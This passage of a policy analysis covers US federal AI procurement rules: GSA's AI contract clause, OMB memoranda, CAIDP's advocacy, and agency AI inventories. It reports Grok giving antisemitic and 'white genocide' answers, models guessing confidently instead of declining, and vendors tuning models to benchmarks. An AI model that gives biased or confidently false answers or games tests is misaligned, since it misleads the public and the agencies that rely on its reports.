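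The interviews support Hickok's point about timing. Cities usually had to sign before they could use a system, and several employees regretted their terms once harms had appeared. One city discovered that its contract allowed only five support calls. But asking before the award did not always work. Vendors often cited intellectual property when refusing to fill in fact sheets or give accuracy figures for different demographic groups. An IT director named in the study as Rebecca could reject a vendor that called basic performance information "proprietary" because her city had made AI review a condition of purchase. In cities where reviewers had no such power, many purchases went ahead anyway.

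Even when vendors answered, staff struggled to use the information. A privacy specialist said her department asked for performance figures but did not know which ones were good enough. This supports Hickok's demand for capable staff. It also supports Sanchez-Graells's argument, since each city was trying to set its own threshold when a regulator could set one for all of them.

### When the buyer wants fewer safeguards

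Hickok's argument depends on a government using its buying power to protect people. The GSA's first draft of a standard AI contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, released in March 2026, would have used that power partly to remove protections. Contractors would have had to license their systems for "any lawful Government purpose". The systems could not have refused requests because of a company's own "discretionary policies", although the company would not have had to retrain its model.

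The same draft contained much that Hickok asks for. On request, contractors would have had to document how a system made decisions, how they had tested it for bias, and the information an agency needed to complete an impact assessment. Agencies could have run their own tests, and contractors would have had to warn them within seven days of finding that a change had increased bias or weakened safeguards. But the government would have kept the documents confidential, and contractors could have waited until 30 days after the award to disclose which AI systems they were using. Hickok wants the public to have this information before the award.

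The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected that companies would have to disable their safety guardrails whenever these obstructed the government. EFF's *Tech Nonprofits to Feds* (2026) called on the GSA to start over. Tillipman thought the draft was right to demand testing, disclosure and a way to leave a vendor, but she found a contradiction in it. Companies sometimes block medical or legal questions because they do not trust the model's answers, so a ban on refusals could make it harder to meet the draft's separate demand for truthful answers. The draft did not settle who would pay if an agency then relied on a wrong answer that the model had stated confidently.

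The GSA conceded the main points in June. It limited the licence to the purposes of each contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), and dropped the ban on refusals, according to *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. It also narrowed the clause to large language models that process government data, which would exclude most of the systems that worry Hickok, such as Clearview's. It promised contractors they would not have to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets. Hickok and Hu would accept the exemption for source code, but trade secrecy is one of the main obstacles she complains about.

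The final version of the clause took effect on 19 October 2026, according to the law firm Covington. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the government may still test a model for bias and safety, and can now suspend its use at any time. The clause also overrides any conflicting company policy, according to Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The GSA planned to add the clause on 6 November to its Multiple Award Schedule, the programme through which agencies buy many commercial products.

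In Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, which had opposed the first draft, called the revised clause a significant improvement. He thought the duty to make models prioritise accuracy and objectivity, which had been reworded from earlier drafts, still left officials some room to put political pressure on vendors. An industry group, the Alliance for Digital Innovation, warned that parts of the clause could keep technology companies out of the public sector. This is the objection Hickok and Hu dismissed, though a lobby group's warning is not evidence that companies will leave.

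The episode partly supports Hickok, since public comment helped remove the purchasing rule's worst provisions. In *The Most Important Phrase in GSA's Revised AI Clause Has No Definition* (2026), however, Tillipman argues that contracts cannot replace legislation because they lack its accountability, deliberation and permanence. The episode also shows how easily purchasing rules can change. The GSA issued the final clause as a deviation from its existing regulation, ahead of a formal rulemaking with no announced date. Until that rulemaking ends, the GSA can rescind the clause without asking Congress.

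## What has CAIDP asked of US federal agencies, and what did they adopt?

The GSA writes contract terms, but the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, sets the wider rules for how federal agencies use and buy AI. CAIDP began pressing OMB for such rules in 2021. OMB has since adopted some version of most of what CAIDP wanted, but its rules are weakest on the checks that Hickok wants before an agency signs a contract.

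### The wait for rules

In December 2020 President Trump signed Executive Order 13960, on trustworthy AI in the federal government, and Congress passed the AI in Government Act. In a letter to the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the president, CAIDP (2023) wrote that both required OMB to seek public comment on rules for agencies. OMB had until June 2021 to publish a "roadmap for the policy guidance". In October 2021 CAIDP warned OMB that the delay put fundamental rights and public safety at risk. Hickok later described June 2021 as the deadline for the guidance itself. OMB published its first draft in November 2023, more than two years late on either reading.

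Five days after the letter, on 8 March 2023, Hickok asked a House subcommittee to help get OMB moving on its "long-delayed rulemaking". She has since described this testimony as an argument for guidance on procurement, but she mainly asked for rules on how agencies use AI. She gave procurement one line, complaining that the United States does not "demand algorithmic accountability" from the companies it pays. According to CAIDP, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, Gerry Connolly, responded that "there have to be guidelines and guideposts". CAIDP renewed its call to OMB in April.

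OMB's *Request for Comments on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (2023) gave the public until 5 December to comment on the draft of memorandum M-24-10. The final version, issued on 28 March 2024, set binding rules for using AI but made only recommendations about buying it. OMB then used the Federal Register's *Request for Information* (2024) to ask for ideas on purchasing, and CAIDP filed comments on the last day, 29 April. That autumn OMB issued M-24-18, a separate memorandum on buying AI.

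Both memoranda lasted about a year or less. In April 2025, after Trump returned to office, OMB replaced them with M-25-21, on using AI, and M-25-22, on buying it. In December 2025 it added M-26-04, which covers only large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

### Three proposals and the rules in force

Hickok (2026) gives her own summary of CAIDP's procurement proposals to OMB in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*. She wrote the article for Lawfare, a legal and security publication, about two years after the procurement comments.

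| CAIDP's proposal, according to Hickok | Rule in force | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors provide impact assessments before purchase | M-25-21: agencies assess "high-impact" uses before deployment | The agency writes the assessment, possibly after signing |
| Public registries of purchased AI systems | M-25-21: agencies publish a yearly inventory of AI uses | The inventory covers uses, not the terms of each contract |
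| Independent evaluation of vendors' claims for all AI | M-25-22: independent evaluation, according to Hickok | M-26-04 does not repeat this for language models |

A use is "high-impact" when the AI's output is a main basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. This is close to the test Hickok proposed in 2022 for compulsory assessments. OMB's decision not to leave the assessment to vendors is also defensible, since a vendor has an interest in a favourable result and may not know how an office will use its product. The timing matters more, because an agency can sign a contract and pay to set up the system before it studies the harm the system might do. Hickok expects walking away to be hardest at that point.

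Her complaint about independent evaluation is less convincing. She describes M-26-04 as a complement to M-25-22. If M-25-22 requires independent evaluation of AI purchases generally, that requirement should also cover language models, whether or not OMB repeated it in December. The risk is that a busy buyer will read the newer memorandum and collect only the vendor's own test scores.

### Her cases under the 2024 rules

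*Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024) explains which public comments on the draft OMB accepted. Several of the accepted comments concerned problems that Hickok's cases illustrate.

M-24-10 partly addressed people's inability to opt out, which is where her argument starts. It required agencies, where practicable, to let people choose a human alternative to an AI-enabled decision. But OMB allowed exceptions, including for AI used solely to prevent, detect or investigate fraud, so people in the position of MiDAS's victims could have had no right to opt out. OMB also refused to add automated decision-making systems to its definition of AI, because they do not always use AI. A federal agency with a fraud detector built on if-then rules, as MiDAS was, could have argued that the memorandum did not apply to it at all.

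The memorandum would have done little for Randal Reid either. OMB added a recommendation that agencies check how accurately a biometric system matches identities, and it classed identifying suspected criminals as a use presumed to affect rights. But when a few commenters asked for the same requirements to apply to state and local governments running federally funded programmes, OMB replied that federal financial assistance was outside the memorandum's scope. Hickok and Hu had counted on federal grants to help extend purchasing rules to places like Jefferson Parish.

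Other commenters wanted OMB to prohibit predictive policing, emotion recognition and biometric categorization, which are also on Hickok and Hu's list of systems to ban. OMB prohibited none of them. Instead, it told agencies not to use AI unless the benefits meaningfully outweighed the risks, which let each agency judge the systems it wanted to use.

### Who laid the groundwork

Hickok writes that CAIDP's proposals "laid the groundwork" for the minimum risk management requirements in OMB's rules. OMB's reply neither confirms nor refutes this, because the office grouped the 208 written submissions it received by theme and referred to their authors only as "commenters".

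The order of events gives her claim limited support. The Policing Project (2023), a centre at New York University's law school, noted in its comments that OMB's draft already required impact assessments and independent evaluation. CAIDP submitted its procurement comments almost six months after that draft and a month after the final M-24-10, so they could have influenced only the later purchasing rules. CAIDP's list of its statements shows no comment on the draft, but the list isn't fully reliable, since it dates Hickok's 2023 testimony to 2022.

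If CAIDP shaped the minimum requirements, it must have done so before November 2023. In a March 2023 letter, CAIDP urged OMB to begin its rulemaking and recommended "independent oversight of AI systems", but did not propose a procedure. Hickok was more specific in her 2022 paper, where she called for compulsory impact assessments about a year before OMB's draft. But that doesn't show that anyone at OMB used the paper.

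Many other groups asked for similar things. In a June 2023 letter published by Advancing Justice – AAJC (2023), a group of organisations called on the administration to make the voluntary principles in its AI Bill of Rights binding through OMB guidance. CDT's *Priorities for Office of Management and Budget Memorandum on Agency Use* (2024) traced one request, for more detailed inventories, to the comments of five organisations, which did not include CAIDP. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) claimed credit on the day the rules came out, writing in *OMB Finalizes Long-Awaited Guidance on Federal AI Use* (2024) that OMB had advanced practices "championed by EPIC", including impact assessments before deployment. On the day CAIDP commented on procurement, six other groups filed EPIC and the Brennan Center for Justice's *Comments Regarding the Office of Management and Budget’s Request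 for Information* (2024).

Congress had also required OMB, in the 2020 Act, to identify best practices for assessing and reducing discriminatory effects, so OMB would have had to address the subject even without lobbying. CAIDP was early and persistent, and it probably deserves some credit for getting OMB to act, but the evidence does not show that OMB based the rules on CAIDP's proposals in particular.

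### Counting the government's AI

Executive Order 13960 introduced the closest thing to CAIDP's public registry, the use case inventory, which is a published list of the AI uses each federal agency must report. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2025) described earlier assessments that found "weak and inconsistent implementation" of the 2020 order and Act. Hickok recalls that the government had published only basic information when she testified in 2023.

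The five organisations in CDT's compilation wanted each inventory entry to describe the system's inputs and outputs, the agency's goal, how it would measure success and which staff would use the system. OMB declined requests to add stricter inventory requirements to its 2024 memorandum, saying that other laws already limited what agencies could publish. Hickok still found that year's inventories more detailed, and thought they gave researchers a better idea of which AI systems the government used for high-impact decisions.

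As of 16 December 2024, agencies had reported more than 1,700 current and planned AI uses, according to Americans for Prosperity (2025), a free-market advocacy group. Hickok gives 2,133 for the beginning of 2025, excluding military and intelligence agencies. The difference more likely reflects late reporting than hundreds of new systems in a few weeks. Comparing either number with the 157 tools Hickok cited for 2020 would not measure growth, because that count did not come from the inventories.

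Soon after Trump returned to office, the government removed the inventory from AI.gov, according to Hickok. CAIDP and other groups urged the government to keep publishing it. *A Call to Uphold OMB Guidance on Federal Agency Use Case Inventories* (Federation of American Scientists, 2025) argued that the existing level of detail helped the public monitor spending and helped agencies find uses of AI that worked. A coalition letter from the ACLU (2025) made the stronger argument that a federal law, the Advancing American AI Act, requires every agency to "prepare and maintain" an inventory. OMB kept the requirement in M-25-21 that April. The campaign may have helped, but OMB could not have abolished the requirement because Congress had imposed it.

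The rule stayed in place, but Hickok writes that the November 2025 deadline passed without the list being published. A government shutdown that lasted until November 12 may explain some of the delay. By March 2026, a few agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, had posted updates that showed many more uses of language models. Hickok mentions news reports suggesting that the total might have doubled, but the last complete count she could give was still 2,133.

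Even a complete inventory would fall short of what CAIDP wanted. Hickok complains that the public cannot see the purchase terms or the risks agencies identified for each system. The federal list also omits purely state and local systems such as MiDAS and COMPAS, which provide some of the best evidence for her argument.

### The memorandum on "unbiased" models

M-26-04 requires that the language models agencies buy be truthful, acknowledge uncertainty and act as "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Hickok welcomes these aims but doubts that the technology can meet them. She writes that language models "simply reflect existing language patterns", cannot reason about causes and have no mechanism for determining facts.

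That is too sweeping. In July 2025, months before she wrote, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. A system that only repeated patterns from its training data could hardly have solved new problems of that difficulty, although a proof is not causal reasoning.

Her worry about models that state falsehoods confidently is better supported, although the problem varies widely between products. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, takes the questions a model failed to answer correctly and measures how often it guessed instead of declining to answer. In its tests of October and November 2026, one leading model guessed on more than half of these questions and another on very few. A low rate doesn't make a model accurate, since it can also come from declining many questions,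 and the tests cover factual knowledge, not the handling of benefit claims. But the variation gives a buyer who needs a model to decline questions it can't answer correctly good reason to test the candidates independently, and this supports Hickok's policy better than her general verdict on the technology does.

Under M-26-04, buyers depend heavily on what vendors tell them. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, lists the information agencies must collect, including acceptable use policies, ways for users to give feedback, and system and data cards, in which developers describe a system's training, tests, limits and risks. Hickok objects that OMB set no minimum level of detail and did not ask where the training data came from. OMB notes in the memorandum that vendors rarely produce model, system and data cards together, which she thinks gives them an excuse to leave some out. She also distrusts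 the scores vendors report on standard tests, because the industry wrote many of those tests and companies can tune their models to do well on them. ExecutiveGov reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has since called on OMB for more guidance on evaluating and auditing AI models.

The lack of detail is worse for components that a vendor gets from other companies. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 describes its training data as "diverse datasets", including public internet content and material from partners and users. A buyer can't tell from this whether the sources were reliable or politically balanced. OMB had previously gone further in M-24-18, which included requirements for the subcomponents of AI systems, such as their models and data. Hickok adds that FedRAMP, the government's security approval for cloud services, would not detect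 bias. OMB reached a similar view in 2024, when it rejected FedRAMP as a way to check compliance with its AI rules, explaining that a program for summarising text needs different tests for news articles than for veterans' benefit applications.

Hickok also objects to the complaints process. Vendors must give users a way to report outputs that break the rules, but in most cases only the vendor receives the report, and the vendor then decides whether to change anything. CAIDP wants a public reporting system instead. This seems right for failures that could affect many agencies, because the others could learn of them from one agency's complaint. The government would have to keep private information out of the published reports.

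### Grok and the existing contracts

Hickok's most serious criticism is that M-26-04 tells agencies to modify existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", although most of the big language model companies had federal contracts by the time it appeared. Hickok wants agencies to review every contract now, suspend vendors that do not comply, and cancel their contracts if they cannot.

Her example is Grok, the language model from Elon Musk's company xAI. A coalition that included CAIDP warned OMB that Grok was "neither objective nor neutral" and that buying or deploying it violated Trump's executive order on unbiased AI. The coalition cited responses in which Grok promoted the claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa and cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. Hickok reports that the government kept expanding its use of Grok, including on GenAI.mil, a Defense Department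 platform open to more than 3 million military and civilian staff.

The administration has not defended such responses. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, told a Senate subcommittee that the consequences of selling the government a model that isn't truthful were "pretty harsh". When asked about Grok and antisemitic conspiracy theories, he said that models that behaved this way would be "subject to the procurement restrictions". As of March 2026, Hickok knew of no action against xAI. The company had blamed the "white genocide" responses, from May 2025, on an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. If that is true, the episode is an example of Hickok's earlier concern that a product can change after an agency has tested and bought it.

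The coalition's examples are of Grok's answers to members of the public, so they may not apply to the version sold to agencies, which may have different instructions and filters. Hickok acknowledges that outsiders know little about these government versions or how agencies test them. Published test results could settle whether the examples apply, but xAI released no system card when it launched Grok 4. xAI admitted to political bias in a later card without explaining in detail what it had done about it, and the card for Grok 4.1 does not contain the word "bias".

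xAI's agreement, signed in September 2025, charges each agency 42 cents and lasts 18 months, which takes it to about March 2027. At that price, an agency can hardly argue that cancelling would waste public money. It might argue that its staff have come to depend on the product, as Hickok warned could happen when Palantir gave its software away.
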